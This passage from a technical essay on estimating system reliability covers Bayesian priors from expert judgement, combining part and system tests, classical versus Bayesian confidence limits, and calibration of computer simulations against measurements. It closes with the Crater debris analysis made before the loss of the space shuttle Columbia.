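Real passes add to $a$ and real failures add to $b$, so the prior acts like a set of imagined test results. The flat prior, which treats every reliability as equally likely, has $a=b=1$. Any amount above 1 in either parameter is, in effect, evidence contributed by the experts.

Booker and colleagues give an example in which the current distribution for one component has $a=81.9$ and $b=1.01$. This is equivalent to adding about 81 passes and almost no failures to a flat prior. The engineers want to know what they would gain by building and testing 40 prototypes. If all 40 pass, $a$ rises to 121.9 and $b$ stays the same. The median reliability rises only from 0.991 to 0.994, but the 5th percentile rises from 0.96 to 0.98, which makes the prototypes look worth paying for.

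The same formula shows how much of that result comes from the experts and how much from the tests:

| Prior | Test results | Posterior | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | None yet | Beta(81.9, 1.01) | 0.964 |
| Experts' | 40 passes | Beta(121.9, 1.01) | 0.976 |
| Flat | 40 passes | Beta(41, 1) | 0.930 |
| Experts' | 39 passes, 1 failure | Beta(120.9, 2.01) | 0.962 |

With a flat prior, the engineers would have to test about 120 prototypes without a failure to reach 0.976, so the experts' opinion replaces about 80 prototypes. A single failure cancels the gain from the other 39 tests, because the prior contains almost no imagined failures, so one real failure greatly increases the total.

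The 0.98 is also a best case, because it assumes that all 40 prototypes pass. Under the experts' distribution, the chance of that is only about 67%, so the engineers had about a one in three chance of paying for the prototypes and getting a 5th percentile no better than before. A fairer "what if" calculation would average over the possible results.

Earlier tests can supply the prior instead of experts, but the analyst then has to decide how much weight to give those tests. In *Bayesian Reliability*, Wilson and Fronczyk (2016) use invented data for a guided bomb that failed in 2 of 14 tests, after 3 failures in 17 trials of an earlier version of the test. Because the earlier trials were only partly realistic, they count as 7 tests instead of 17. With a flat prior, the mean reliability is 0.81. Wilson and Fronczyk report that including the earlier trials at this reduced weight raises it to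 0.85, but the formula they print gives 0.82. The weight of seven is a judgement, and they recommend repeating the calculation with other reasonable priors to see how much the answer changes.

### Mixing distributions or multiplying them

PREDICT also has a simpler way of merging old and new information, which is to average the distributions:

$$f_{\text{new}} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$$

The experts often choose the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, which add up to one, and the analysts show them how other weights would change the result. Booker and colleagues point out that when the two distributions overlap, Bayes' theorem gives a narrower result than a mixture does.

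The difference can be large. Suppose the engineers give equal weight to the experts' distribution in the example above and to the distribution from 40 passes with a flat prior. The 5th percentile of the mixture is about 0.943, compared with 0.964 for the experts' distribution alone, so 40 tests without a failure have made the engineers less confident. Bayes' theorem gives 0.976, because it treats the tests and the experts' knowledge as separate pieces of evidence about the same quantity.

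Mixing is safer when the sources contradict each other. If 8 of the 40 prototypes fail, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior with a mean of 0.93 and a 90% range of roughly 0.88 to 0.96. But the experts had put the chance that reliability is 0.93 or less at about 0.3%, and the test results alone imply about the same chance that it is 0.93 or more. The posterior is therefore concentrated on values that neither source supports. A mixture keeps two peaks, one near 0.8 and the other near 0.99, which shows the engineers that something is wrong. They can then look for the cause, such as a bad batch of prototypes or an expert assumption that no longer holds.

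### From the parts to the system and back

A series system works only if every part works. The analyst multiplies random draws from the parts' posteriors to get a distribution for the system's reliability, as the Delphi analysts did with the elicited distributions. If two parts share test data, the analyst has to draw their values together, because an error in the shared data affects both.

In PREDICT, the analysts work upwards one level at a time. They combine the component distributions into a prior for the subsystem, merge this prior with any opinion or data about the subsystem itself, and use the result as an input to the next level.

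Using a system test to update the estimates for individual parts is harder. Suppose that a test of the complete system changes its estimated reliability to 0.9. If the system has two parts in series, both could have a reliability of about 0.95, or one could be perfect and the other 0.9, and infinitely many other pairs fit equally well. The engineers still need an estimate for each part, because they will have to update it if new data on that part arrive later. Booker and colleagues suggest dividing the change among the parts in proportion to their contributions and requiring that the new part estimates reproduce the system result when combined. They acknowledge that even this may not give a unique solution.

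Analysts can avoid the problem by putting all the data into one likelihood. Wilson and Fronczyk give an example with three parts in series and some tests of the whole system:

| Item | Passes | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Part 2 | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Part 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Complete system | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |

Since the system's reliability is $R_1R_2R_3$, the likelihood for all the data is

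$$R_1^8(1-R_1)^2\; R_2^7(1-R_2)^2\; R_3^3(1-R_3)\; (R_1R_2R_3)^{10}(1-R_1R_2R_3)^2$$

The system tests now inform the estimates for the parts automatically. The part tests alone suggest a system reliability of 0.47, far below the 0.83 from the system tests. The likelihood is highest when the three parts have reliabilities of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.90, which gives 0.68 for the system. The estimate for part 3 moves most because that part had the fewest tests of its own. This compromise is sensible if the gap is due to chance, but not if the part tests were harsher than real use, because the analyst has then combined estimates of two different quantities.

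When a system test fails, it may be unclear which part was responsible. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) reviews a method that can still use such a result. The likelihood includes the reliability of each part that worked and one minus the reliability of each part that failed. For a group of parts that may have caused the failure, it includes one minus the product of their reliabilities, which is the probability that at least one of them failed.

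### Priors that contradict each other

Priors that look harmless for each part can imply an absurd prior for the system. If an analyst has no opinion about ten parts in series and gives each a flat prior, each part has an expected reliability of 0.5, and the system has an expected reliability of $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. These priors also imply that the probability of the system's reliability exceeding 0.5 is about four in a billion.

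Wilson and colleagues also give the reverse case. If the system has a flat prior and all ten parts have the same prior, the expected reliability of each part must be $2^{-1/10}$, or about 0.93. Each part's prior is then a less familiar distribution, the negative log-gamma, in which $-\ln R$ follows a gamma distribution.

This choice can matter more than the tests. Suppose that each of the ten parts passes all 20 of its tests, and two analysts use these results with priors that each would say assume nothing. The first puts flat priors on the parts and gets an expected system reliability of $(21/22)^{10}$, or 0.63. The second uses negative log-gamma priors on the parts that make the system's prior flat, and gets $21/22$, or 0.95.

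Real opinions can conflict in the same way. If engineers assign each of ten parts the distribution in PREDICT's example, which has a mean of 0.988, they imply a system reliability of about 0.88. Asked directly about the system, they might say 0.95. PREDICT merges the two opinions, but that counts the engineers' knowledge twice if they based both answers on the same experience. It would be better to show them the 0.88 and ask which answer they want to change.

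### Data that are not simply passes and failures

Most real evidence is more complicated than a count of passes. Wilson and colleagues describe models for several kinds of data. In each, the analyst writes reliability as a function of unknown parameters, and every data set contributes a factor to the likelihood of those parameters.

When a part is tested at different ages, logistic regression models the log-odds of a pass as a straight-line function of age. In a simulated example, engineers test a part 25 times at each of eight ages up to 20 years. They see one failure at 4 years, two at 15 and six at 20. These results are enough to estimate how quickly the part deteriorates.

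With lifetime data, each observed failure time contributes its probability density to the likelihood, for example under a Weibull model. A part still working at 20 years contributes the probability of surviving at least that long, so parts that have not failed also count as evidence.

**Degradation.** Engineers may be able to measure something, such as an output voltage, that declines before the part fails. In the review's model, a part starts at level $\alpha$ and loses $1/\beta_j$ each year, with a different $\beta_j$ for each part. It fails when it falls to a critical level $L$, so its lifetime is

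$$T_j = (\alpha - L)\,\beta_j$$

The measurements and the lifetimes therefore depend on the same parameters. Wilson and colleagues simulated 80 parts at 20 years of age, of which 4 had failed, and added a single degradation measurement for each year. Predictions a few years ahead were still very uncertain, but considerably better than those from the lifetimes alone. The model also estimated the critical level as 17.6, with a 90% range of 2.3 to 34.6, when the true value was 20. Engineers can use such an estimate to check a threshold they have long assumed, although this range is too wide to be much help.

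A hierarchical model for similar systems gives each system its own parameters but assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates at the same time. The estimates for a system with little data then also draw on data from the others. The review applies this to a Los Alamos supercomputer made up of 48 similar computers, all of which had to work for a job to finish. One of the 48 differed in structure and use and failed far more often than the rest, so the assumption of similarity has limits.

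If engineers inspected whichever items were easiest to reach instead of a random sample, the model can include an unknown bias towards or away from defective items. In one real case, the data were not enough to determine the direction of the bias, but keeping the sample and modelling the bias still gave a more precise estimate than discarding the sample.

Part tests usually improve the estimate of a system's reliability by less than one would expect from their number. In another example from the review, engineers have 10 lifetimes from the complete system and 20 from each of its three parts. The 60 part tests improve the estimate, but by less than 20 more system tests would.

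### Two tools for military systems

TRACS (Transport Reliability Assessment Calculation System) uses several of these ideas to predict the reliability of military vehicles. Fenton and Neil (2006), in another *Comment* on Bedford and colleagues' paper, explain that they helped to build it because conventional predictions ignored how well a company designed and built its products, and tended to be too optimistic. TRACS first uses a hierarchical model to estimate failure rates for families of components, then adds them up to get a distribution for the vehicle's failure rate. Engineers update this with data from prototypes, trials and pre-production vehicles. At each stage, experts also rate factors such as the competence of subcontractors, the quality of the design documents and the skills of the staff, and TRACS uses these ratings to adjust the failure rates.

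In 2006, the British defence company QinetiQ was using TRACS routinely, from procurement to operation. Fenton and Neil say it had "some success" but do not compare its predictions with what happened later. Ratings of staff and documents may well improve a prediction, but only such a comparison could show whether TRACS gives them the right weight.

*Calculating System Reliability with SRFYDO* (Morzinski, Anderson-Cook and Klamann, 2010) describes a tool that Los Alamos developed to estimate the reliability of missiles. The traditional approach uses only flight tests, which are expensive and destroy the missile. SRFYDO also uses component tests, engineering judgement and data from other versions of the missile that share the same parts. Users enter the components of each version, the flight results, the component measurements and the priors in spreadsheets. For every flight, they record whether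 each component worked, failed, belonged to a group in which at least one failed, or provided no information. The model can include age and up to two other measures of wear, such as the hours that a missile has spent hanging from an aircraft.

SRFYDO then estimates the reliability of each component and of the system by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws random samples from a posterior too complicated to write down. In one sample output, with data up to about age 20, the results were:

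| Age | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The range widens sharply beyond the last data, and Morzinski and colleagues advise users not to predict more than 50% past that point.

The method has fourteen stated assumptions, and its results may be nonsensical if these do not hold. The system must be a series system whose components fail independently and whose component measurements drift linearly with age. The tested missiles must be similar in age and use, so users cannot combine flights of deployed missiles with component tests of missiles that never left storage. The priors must come from knowledge other than the test data, since otherwise the same tests count twice. An exploratory mode plots the data so that users can check these conditions before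 running the full calculation.

Morzinski and colleagues tested SRFYDO on hundreds of simulated systems with known reliability and compared it with standard methods on parts of the data. They found excellent agreement, and several branches of the US military were using the tool. The simulations are good evidence that it calculates correctly, but weaker evidence about real missiles, whose components may not age linearly or fail independently.

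### Classical and Bayesian methods on the same system

In *Quantifying Reliability Uncertainty* (Lorio, Dvorack and colleagues, 2009), teams from Sandia and Los Alamos tried two methods on the same problem. They invented test data and a system about as complex as the laboratories' top-level models of nuclear weapons. The system had seven blocks in series and a section with redundant components. One component had failed 6 times in 31,484 tests, and another had passed all 106 of its tests. One block represented possible failure modes for which there were no data.

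The Sandia team used classical statistics, which bases uncertainty on sampling error alone. They calculated the mean and variance of each component's estimated reliability and carried them through the system formula. A pass-or-fail experiment with about 681 tests would have about the same mean and variance, so they used its confidence interval for the system. The Los Alamos team gave the blocks priors, mostly flat ones, updated them with the data and combined the posteriors by random sampling.

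Both teams did the calculation twice. They first assumed that the component with 106 passes and the block without data were perfectly reliable. In the second calculation, the classical team gave the component a failure probability of 0.0065, while the Bayesian team allowed for uncertainty in the reliability of both the component and the block.

| Treatment of the two items | Classical estimate and 90% interval | Bayesian median and 90% interval |
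|---|---|---|
| Both perfect | 0.9911 (0.9855 to 0.9975) | 0.9941 (0.9852 to 0.9972) |
| Uncertain | 0.9847 (0.9785 to 0.9963) | 0.9880 (0.9767 to 0.9935) |

The intervals in the first row are almost identical. The central estimates differ more than they appear to, because a reliability of 0.9911 means about 50% more failures than 0.9941. In both methods, the treatment of the two items mattered much more than the choice of statistics. Lorio and colleagues also caution that their example had plenty of data, which is when the two methods ought to agree. Because the system was fictional, the agreement shows only that the methods are consistent with each other.

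The choice of supposedly vague prior strongly affects the estimate for the component with 106 passes. Its 95% interval for reliability is 0.966 to 0.9998 with a flat prior on the component, and 0.991 to 1 with the negative log-gamma prior that keeps the prior for its block flat. For the block without data, the Bayesian team used an expert-style prior that gives the failure probability a 50% chance of exceeding 0.5% and a 5% chance of exceeding 1%. That block accounted for about a quarter of the uncertainty in the final answer, and the classical method could not include it.

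Both calculations also projected the output of one component to an age of 130 years, although nearly all the simulated measurements came from units less than 20 years old. This projection is far beyond the 50% limit that Morzinski and colleagues later recommended for SRFYDO. Lorio and colleagues acknowledge that both results would be invalid if the component began to age differently.

### Doing without an expert prior

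Some statisticians prefer not to use expert priors. In maximum likelihood estimation, the analyst reports the reliabilities that make the observed results most probable, as in the three-part calculation above. *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests* applies this method to an aircraft-missile system and a reactor's emergency cooling system, and gives confidence regions for the estimates. According to the paper, the usual normal approximation can fail for very reliable systems.

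A stricter approach guarantees that a 90% lower limit will be at or below the true system reliability at least 90% of the time, whatever the true reliabilities of the parts are. Li's *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) uses a method that Robert Buehler proposed in 1957. The analyst first ranks every possible set of test results by the system reliability it suggests. For any assumed reliabilities of the parts, the analyst can then calculate the chance of getting results that rank at least as high as the actual ones. The 90% lower limit is the lowest system reliability for which this chance exceeds 10%.

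Li's main example has two parts in series, one with 6 passes in 6 tests and the other with 8 in 8. The probability of these results is $r_1^6 r_2^8$, which cannot exceed $(r_1r_2)^6$. The limit is therefore $0.1^{1/6}$, or 0.681, the same as for six passes in six tests of the complete system. The second part's two extra tests do not raise the limit, because all the unreliability might lie in the first part.

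Other methods give quite different 90% lower limits for the same 14 passes. The Bayesian figures here follow from the gamma form of the priors:

| Method | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| Separate 95% limits for the two parts, multiplied together | 0.417 |
| Bayesian, flat prior on each part | 0.61 |
| Buehler limit | 0.681 |
| Bayesian, equal part priors that make the system prior flat | 0.75 |

The last row shows the main classical objection to priors. Suppose the part with 8 tests is perfect and the other has a reliability just below the limit of 0.75. Both parts will then pass all their tests about 17% of the time, and each time the analyst will report a limit that is too high. Using the prior raises the limit but gives up the guarantee. Many people also find priors arbitrary, as Wilson and Fronczyk acknowledge, and a prior that gives some value zero probability will rule it out whatever the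 tests show.

Bayesians reply that the classical methods also depend on judgement, but without making it explicit. An engineer has to decide which data are relevant and how the parts fit together before using either kind of method. The order in which Buehler's method ranks the results is also a choice, and Li insists that the analyst fix it before starting the computation. In the 2009 study, Sandia's classical rule for a component that had never failed could use a failure probability predicted before production, which is an expert's opinion without any stated uncertainty. Lorio and colleagues add that, even for components that did fail, the classical calculation depends on the values it would have used if there had been no failures.

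The classical guarantee also has practical drawbacks. It protects against the least favourable split of unreliability between the parts, which the engineers may have good reason to rule out. In one of Li's checks, the limit was right in 94% of cases instead of the required 90%, and in two others it was always right, so the method often understates reliability. The method also requires a difficult computation. An ordinary search for the minimum approaches it from above, so stopping early gives a limit that is too high. Li proved that a search which rules out whole regions of possible values never gives a limit that is too high, but tested it only on systems with one or two parts. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parts, which is a serious restriction for a spacecraft.

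Frequentist and Bayesian methods both depend on knowing how the parts combine. If the parts interfere with each other once assembled, a Buehler limit for a series system is as wrong as a Bayesian posterior. Wilson and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the system's odds of success by an unknown factor, $e^{\beta}$, where $\beta=0$ means that the series formula is exact. Only system tests can provide information about $\beta$. In their example with two parts, a system test costs 30 times as much as a part test. The best plan is to spend the whole budget on part tests if the series formula is certainly right, but when $\beta$ is very uncertain, the best plan they found was 83 system tests and 10 part tests.

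## Computer simulations and the judgements they depend on

Component and system tests cover only the conditions that engineers can create and pay for. For other conditions, such as a reactor accident that has never happened, engineers rely on computer simulations, which solve equations that describe the physics. Each run gives a single result for one set of inputs, so to estimate a probability, analysts have to judge how uncertain the inputs are and how far the simulation may be from reality.

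### From uncertain inputs to a failure probability

The analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each distribution and run the simulation with those values. They repeat this thousands of times. The failure probability is the share of runs in which the output crosses a limit that the engineers have defined as failure.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, use a simulation simple enough to follow by hand. It predicts how much light a mirror still reflects after heating. The mirrors are for machines that make computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light, and heat damages them by making their thin layers mix. The predicted reflectance is

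$$y^S = 0.68\,e^{-0.28\,k\sqrt{t}}, \qquad \ln k = \frac{u}{120}-\theta_1-\frac{\theta_2\,u}{150}, \qquad u = T-350$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, $t$ is the heating time, and $k$ sets how fast the damage builds up. The inputs $\theta_1$ (the strength of a barrier between the layers) and $\theta_2$ (the sensitivity of the mixing to heat) are hard to measure directly, so Li and Xiong treat every value of $\theta_1$ from 0.4 to 1.2, and of $\theta_2$ from 0.3 to 0.9, as equally likely.

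Suppose that a mirror fails when its reflectance drops below 0.45, and that an engineer heats it with $T=450$ and $t=2$. By the formula, it fails if $\theta_1+\tfrac{2}{3}\theta_2$ is less than about 0.79. About 6% of the possible combinations meet this condition, so about 57 in every 1,000 simulation runs would end in failure. If a more confident engineer halves the width of both ranges and keeps the same midpoints, no combination fails, and the estimated probability of failure drops to zero. The physics and the failure limit are the same in both cases, so the drop comes entirely from a different opinion about two quantities that nobody has measured.

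The 6% expresses epistemic uncertainty if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the same in every mirror, and aleatory uncertainty if they vary from mirror to mirror. When a simulation has inputs of both kinds, analysts can separate them with two nested loops. The outer loop samples the quantities that are fixed but unknown, and the inner loop samples those that vary between units. Each pass of the outer loop gives one failure frequency, and all the passes together give the "probability of frequency" that the National Research Council committee recommended.

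To estimate the probability of a rare failure, say one in 100,000, to within about 10%, an analyst needs about 100 failures, and so about ten million runs. Each run takes an instant with the mirror formula but can take hours with a detailed simulation. Analysts therefore usually run the full simulation at a limited number of well-spread settings, fit a quick statistical formula to the results, and use that formula as a substitute.

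Kapusuzoglu, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Bayesian Calibration of a Multi-Component Dynamic System Model*, did this for the rotor blades of a gas turbine. Each run of their full simulation produces more than 1.4 million numbers for every quantity of interest. They compressed these to 20 features that kept 99% of the variation, and trained a substitute model on 66 runs. They then used it to try 10,000 sets of input values in 48 minutes on a desktop computer.

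A substitute adds its own error. One common type, the Gaussian process, is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Its predictions pass through or close to the training runs and are more uncertain between them, so the analyst can include the added uncertainty in the result. Failures tend to happen at extreme input values, where there may be few training runs. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues therefore added runs in the regions that mattered most.

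### Deciding what to simulate and what to test

No choice of input ranges can make up for physics the simulation leaves out. Li and Xiong list several effects the mirror formula omits, including growing roughness, unevenly deposited films and sudden changes when internal stresses relax.

For reactors, panels of specialists decide which physics to include in a simulation. They use a method called the phenomena identification and ranking table, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research programme introduced in the late 1980s for loss-of-coolant accidents. The panel first chooses an accident and a measure of harm, such as the highest temperature of the metal cladding around the fuel. It then divides the accident into phases and the plant into parts, and lists the physical processes at work in each. Finally, the members rate every process by its influence on that measure. The heat already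 stored in the fuel, for example, matters much more in the first seconds than later.

Many panels also rate how well people understand each process. An influential but poorly understood process gets new experiments and more detailed modelling, while one with little influence can be modelled crudely. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, and it leaves a record that others can challenge. But a process that no panel member thinks of gets no equations or tests. And if members base their ratings on runs of an existing simulation, those runs cannot show how important an omitted process is.

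Choosing the experiments for comparison also takes judgement. They are usually smaller, cooler or simpler than the situation of interest, and someone has to decide whether they are similar enough. If an experiment barely involves the process in doubt, its agreement with the simulation is weak evidence that the simulation is right. For the mirrors, the high-temperature tests are the most informative, but they are also the most expensive and may damage the samples.

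### The gap between a simulation and reality

When measurements exist, engineers can fit the simulation by adjusting its uncertain inputs until the output matches. For a long time they did this ad hoc and then used the fitted values to make predictions as if the values were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that keeps the remaining uncertainty about the inputs and also corrects for the simulation's own errors. Kennedy and O'Hagan illustrated it with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia and with a simulated nuclear accident. In Li and Xiong's notation, their equation is

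$$y^F(x)=\eta\,y^S(x,\theta_0)+\delta(x)+\epsilon$$

- $y^F(x)$ is the measurement under conditions $x$ that the experimenter can set, such as the temperature and heating time.
- $y^S(x,\theta_0)$ is the output of the simulation under the same conditions, with the unknown inputs at their best-fitting values $\theta_0$.
- $\eta$ is a scale factor for a simulation whose output is too high or too low by a constant proportion. Many later users leave it out, which amounts to setting it to one.
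- $\delta(x)$ is the model discrepancy, the difference from reality that remains at the best inputs. It can change with the conditions.
- $\epsilon$ is the measurement error, which is different each time the experimenter repeats the test.

Repeating a test averages out $\epsilon$ but does not reduce $\delta$. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave $\delta$ a Gaussian process prior, so the analyst has to specify how large the discrepancy is likely to be and how quickly it can change with the conditions.

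The difficulty is that the data do not show how much of a mismatch comes from wrong inputs and how much from a wrong model. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015), a set of O'Hagan's lecture slides, has an example of a simple machine whose simulated output is proportional to the effort put in, so that output $=\theta x$. Suppose that engineers measure outputs of 0.60, 1.10 and 1.50 at efforts of 1, 2 and 3, with negligible measurement error. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

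| Assumed $\theta$ | Simulated output at efforts 1, 2, 3 | Discrepancy needed to match the data | Prediction at effort 6 if the discrepancy fades to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50, 1.00, 1.50 | +0.10, +0.10, 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.60, 1.20, 1.80 | 0, −0.10, −0.30 | 3.6 |
| 0.65 | 0.65, 1.30, 1.95 | −0.05, −0.20, −0.45 | 3.9 |

Every row matches the measurements perfectly, so further tests at these efforts could not show which row is right. An analyst who ignores the discrepancy and fits the closest straight line gets $\theta=0.52$, and becomes more certain of that value with every new batch of tests.

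Suppose an engineer who knows the machine says that the discrepancy is due to friction, which always reduces the output and grows with the square of the effort. This rules out the first row, where the discrepancy is positive, and the second, where there is none at effort 1. Only $\theta=0.65$ fits, with a loss of $0.05x^2$. The prediction at effort 6 is then $3.9-1.8=2.1$, far below every figure in the last column. Because the engineer's claim is so specific, the data can also test it. If the loss grew with the cube of the effort, the first two measurements would imply an output of 1.40 at effort 3, but the measured output is 1.50.

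Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the simple machine in *Learning about Physical Parameters*. According to Li and Xiong's summary, they showed that ignoring the discrepancy gives biased and overconfident estimates of both the inputs and the predictions. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) reports that adding a discrepancy term with a vague prior still leaves the estimated inputs biased, and that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan supplied this knowledge by restricting the Gaussian process to curves of a plausible shape, as *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) recounts.

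Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the problem. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the prior for the discrepancy can keep influencing the estimated inputs however many measurements there are. For instance, in one of Li and Xiong's simulated examples, the true input was 2.5 and the allowed range was 1.5 to 3.5. The Kennedy-O'Hagan method had a typical error of about 0.5 with 11 measurements, and the error was no smaller with 61.

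This matters less if engineers only want predictions for the conditions they have tested. All three rows of the table agree at efforts 1, 2 and 3, and a smooth curve will not be far off between them. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, proved that under certain mathematical conditions the method's predictions converge on the true response, even though its estimates of the inputs can be unreasonable. But engineers often want to use a fitted input elsewhere. If they record 0.50 as the efficiency of a material and use it to simulate another machine, the new simulation will include the error in that value but not the discrepancy that compensated for it. The same concern applies to nuclear weapons codes, which have adjustable parameters fitted to past tests.

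### Predicting beyond the tested range

Reliability questions are often about conditions outside the tested range, where there are no measurements to correct the simulation. If the correction is modelled as a standard Gaussian process with a mean of zero, it shrinks towards zero away from the data, as in the last column of the table. The correction therefore fades where the simulation may be least accurate.

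Li and Xiong tested several methods on 100 reflectance measurements from mirrors. They fitted each method to the measurements at temperatures up to 400 and then predicted those above 400. The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the discrepancy:

| Method | Assumption | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy-O'Hagan | The discrepancy is a smooth curve around zero | 0.030 | 97.5% |
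| Orthogonal discrepancy | Small changes in the inputs could not imitate the discrepancy | 0.023 | 60% |
| Closest fit | The best inputs are those that bring the output closest to the data | 0.113 | 0% |
| Li and Xiong's | The discrepancy averages zero over chosen parts of the tested range | 0.011 | 100% |

The second and third methods gave narrow distributions for $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, but many or all of the new measurements fell outside their predicted ranges. The Kennedy-O'Hagan method left both inputs almost as uncertain as before, and the new measurements were consistent with its wide ranges. A narrow distribution for an input may only mean that the method's assumption favours one value.

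Li and Xiong's own method did best, but the evidence for it is limited. They ran the comparison themselves, on a single data set that a company had supplied and they had altered for confidentiality. They assumed by default that the discrepancy averages zero, with no physical reason to expect this. Their method was extremely accurate in the simulated example with the true input of 2.5, but in that example the discrepancy did average zero over the tested range. They also report an example in which deliberately wrong averages did little harm. An engineer with a new simulation cannot know in advance whether its discrepancy will average zero.

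In practice, someone usually has to judge the size of the discrepancy. According to the *Discussion* of expert assessment in the manual for MOGP Emulator, a program that builds statistical substitutes for simulations, expert judgement is especially important when there are only a few measurements, because formal methods may not be appropriate. Analysts can elicit the discrepancy like any other quantity, by asking experts how far a measured reflectance might be from the simulated one.

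The expert's judgement of the simulation's error can matter more than everything else in the calculation. With the confident engineer's narrow input ranges, no run of the mirror simulation failed. Suppose an expert says that the simulation could still be wrong at $T=450$, and describes its error by a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.03, about the size of the Kennedy-O'Hagan error in the test above. The failure probability then rises from zero to about 3%. With a standard deviation of 0.06, it rises to about 15%.

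### Linking measurements and expert knowledge in one network

The turbine study by Kapusuzoglu and colleagues (published in a journal in 2023 and posted again in August 2026) shows how these judgements combine in a larger problem. Hot turbine blades slowly stretch under load, a process called creep, and eventually fail. The full simulation has four uncertain inputs. Three, the thickness of a protective coating and two creep properties of the metal, can differ from blade to blade. The fourth, which governs the temperature of the metal, is the same for all blades.

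The measurements were uneven:

| Measurement | Blades | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthening at the tip | 100 | 3 |
| Deformation at 6,448 points on the surface | 1 | 3 |
| Creep strain at one point inside, which destroys the blade | 3 | 1 each |

The team combined them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and each arrow a conditional probability. Networks for simple parts can become nodes in a larger network, so specialists in different fields can each contribute the part they know. The team started with the tip measurements, alternately updating the three blade inputs and the shared input, each time holding the other fixed, until the results stopped changing. The posteriors then became the priors for separate analyses of the surface data and the creep data, so 100 cheap measurements helped the team interpret three expensive ones.

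The team used expert knowledge at several points. It chose the ranges of the inputs, used expert opinion to select where to check the substitute, and tried several formulas for the discrepancy before settling on one. It could not estimate everything from so few data, for the same reason as in the simple machine, so it assumed a constant value of 0.00001 for the standard deviation of the discrepancy.

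Including the discrepancy improved the predictions of surface deformation, and the measurements fell within the predicted ranges. But when the team updated the model step by step, as if the data were arriving in real time, some of the results did not capture the uncertainty adequately. Nobody knows the true values of the inputs, so the team could not check its estimates against them. The network records where each judgement enters and carries its effects through the rest of the calculation, whether the judgement is good or bad.

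### Crater and the loss of *Columbia*

In January 2003, 81.7 seconds after the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had to judge the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report of August 2003, describes how they used a Boeing program called Crater, which estimates how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

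$$p=\frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth, $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the debris, and $V$ is the part of its speed directed into the tile. $V^*$ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers on the Apollo programme developed the equation in 1966 to predict damage from tiny meteoroids. Others later adapted it to tiles and checked it against tests with ice and foam.

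Those tests used pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. The board estimated that the foam that hit *Columbia* was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large, and at the time the team believed it might be 640 times as large. The equation was valid for diameters of up to 2 inches, but the team entered a diameter of 6 inches. At the same speed and density, the equation predicts a depth about eleven times as great for the team's cylinder, which was 6 inches wide and 20 inches long, as for the largest test cylinder, which was 3/8 of an inch wide and 3 inches long. The prediction therefore depended on exponents that nobody had checked at that size.

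Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath to the heat of re-entry. The engineers gave two reasons for discounting this result. Crater had predicted deeper damage than actually occurred in the tests with small pieces, and the equation ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The first reason assumed that the error seen with small pieces would go in the same direction for a piece hundreds of times larger. The second was a fair point, although nobody calculated how much difference the layer would make. The board judged that Crater is conservative within its tested limits and that its precision outside them is unknown.

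For the wing's leading edge, which is made of reinforced carbon-carbon panels instead of tiles, the team used a similar formula based on ice tests from 1984. It indicated that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. In one of the team's 15 scenarios, the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged that it would not break through at that angle. Some of them were uncomfortable with this, but the team did no further analysis of the edge.

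The foam had in fact hit the leading edge. Hot gas entered the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that in a test that July, investigators fired a 1.67-pound piece of foam at one of the panels at 777 feet per second, and it punched a hole about 16 inches square. In its findings, which Spaceflight Now reprinted, the board judged Crater and NASA's other tools inadequate for assessing debris damage.

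The fatal damage was to the carbon panels, so the accident does not show that Crater's alarming figure for the tiles was right. The error was in the reasoning about the extrapolation. For both the tiles and the panels, the calculations indicated serious damage, and the engineers used judgement to reach a reassuring conclusion without stating how uncertain that judgement was.

The engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it to the foam, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced users. At their briefing, the team stressed that they did not know where the foam had struck and that they had used Crater far outside its database. The manager who passed their findings on to the mission's leaders mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but not the size of the extrapolation, and the leaders heard that there was no safety issue.

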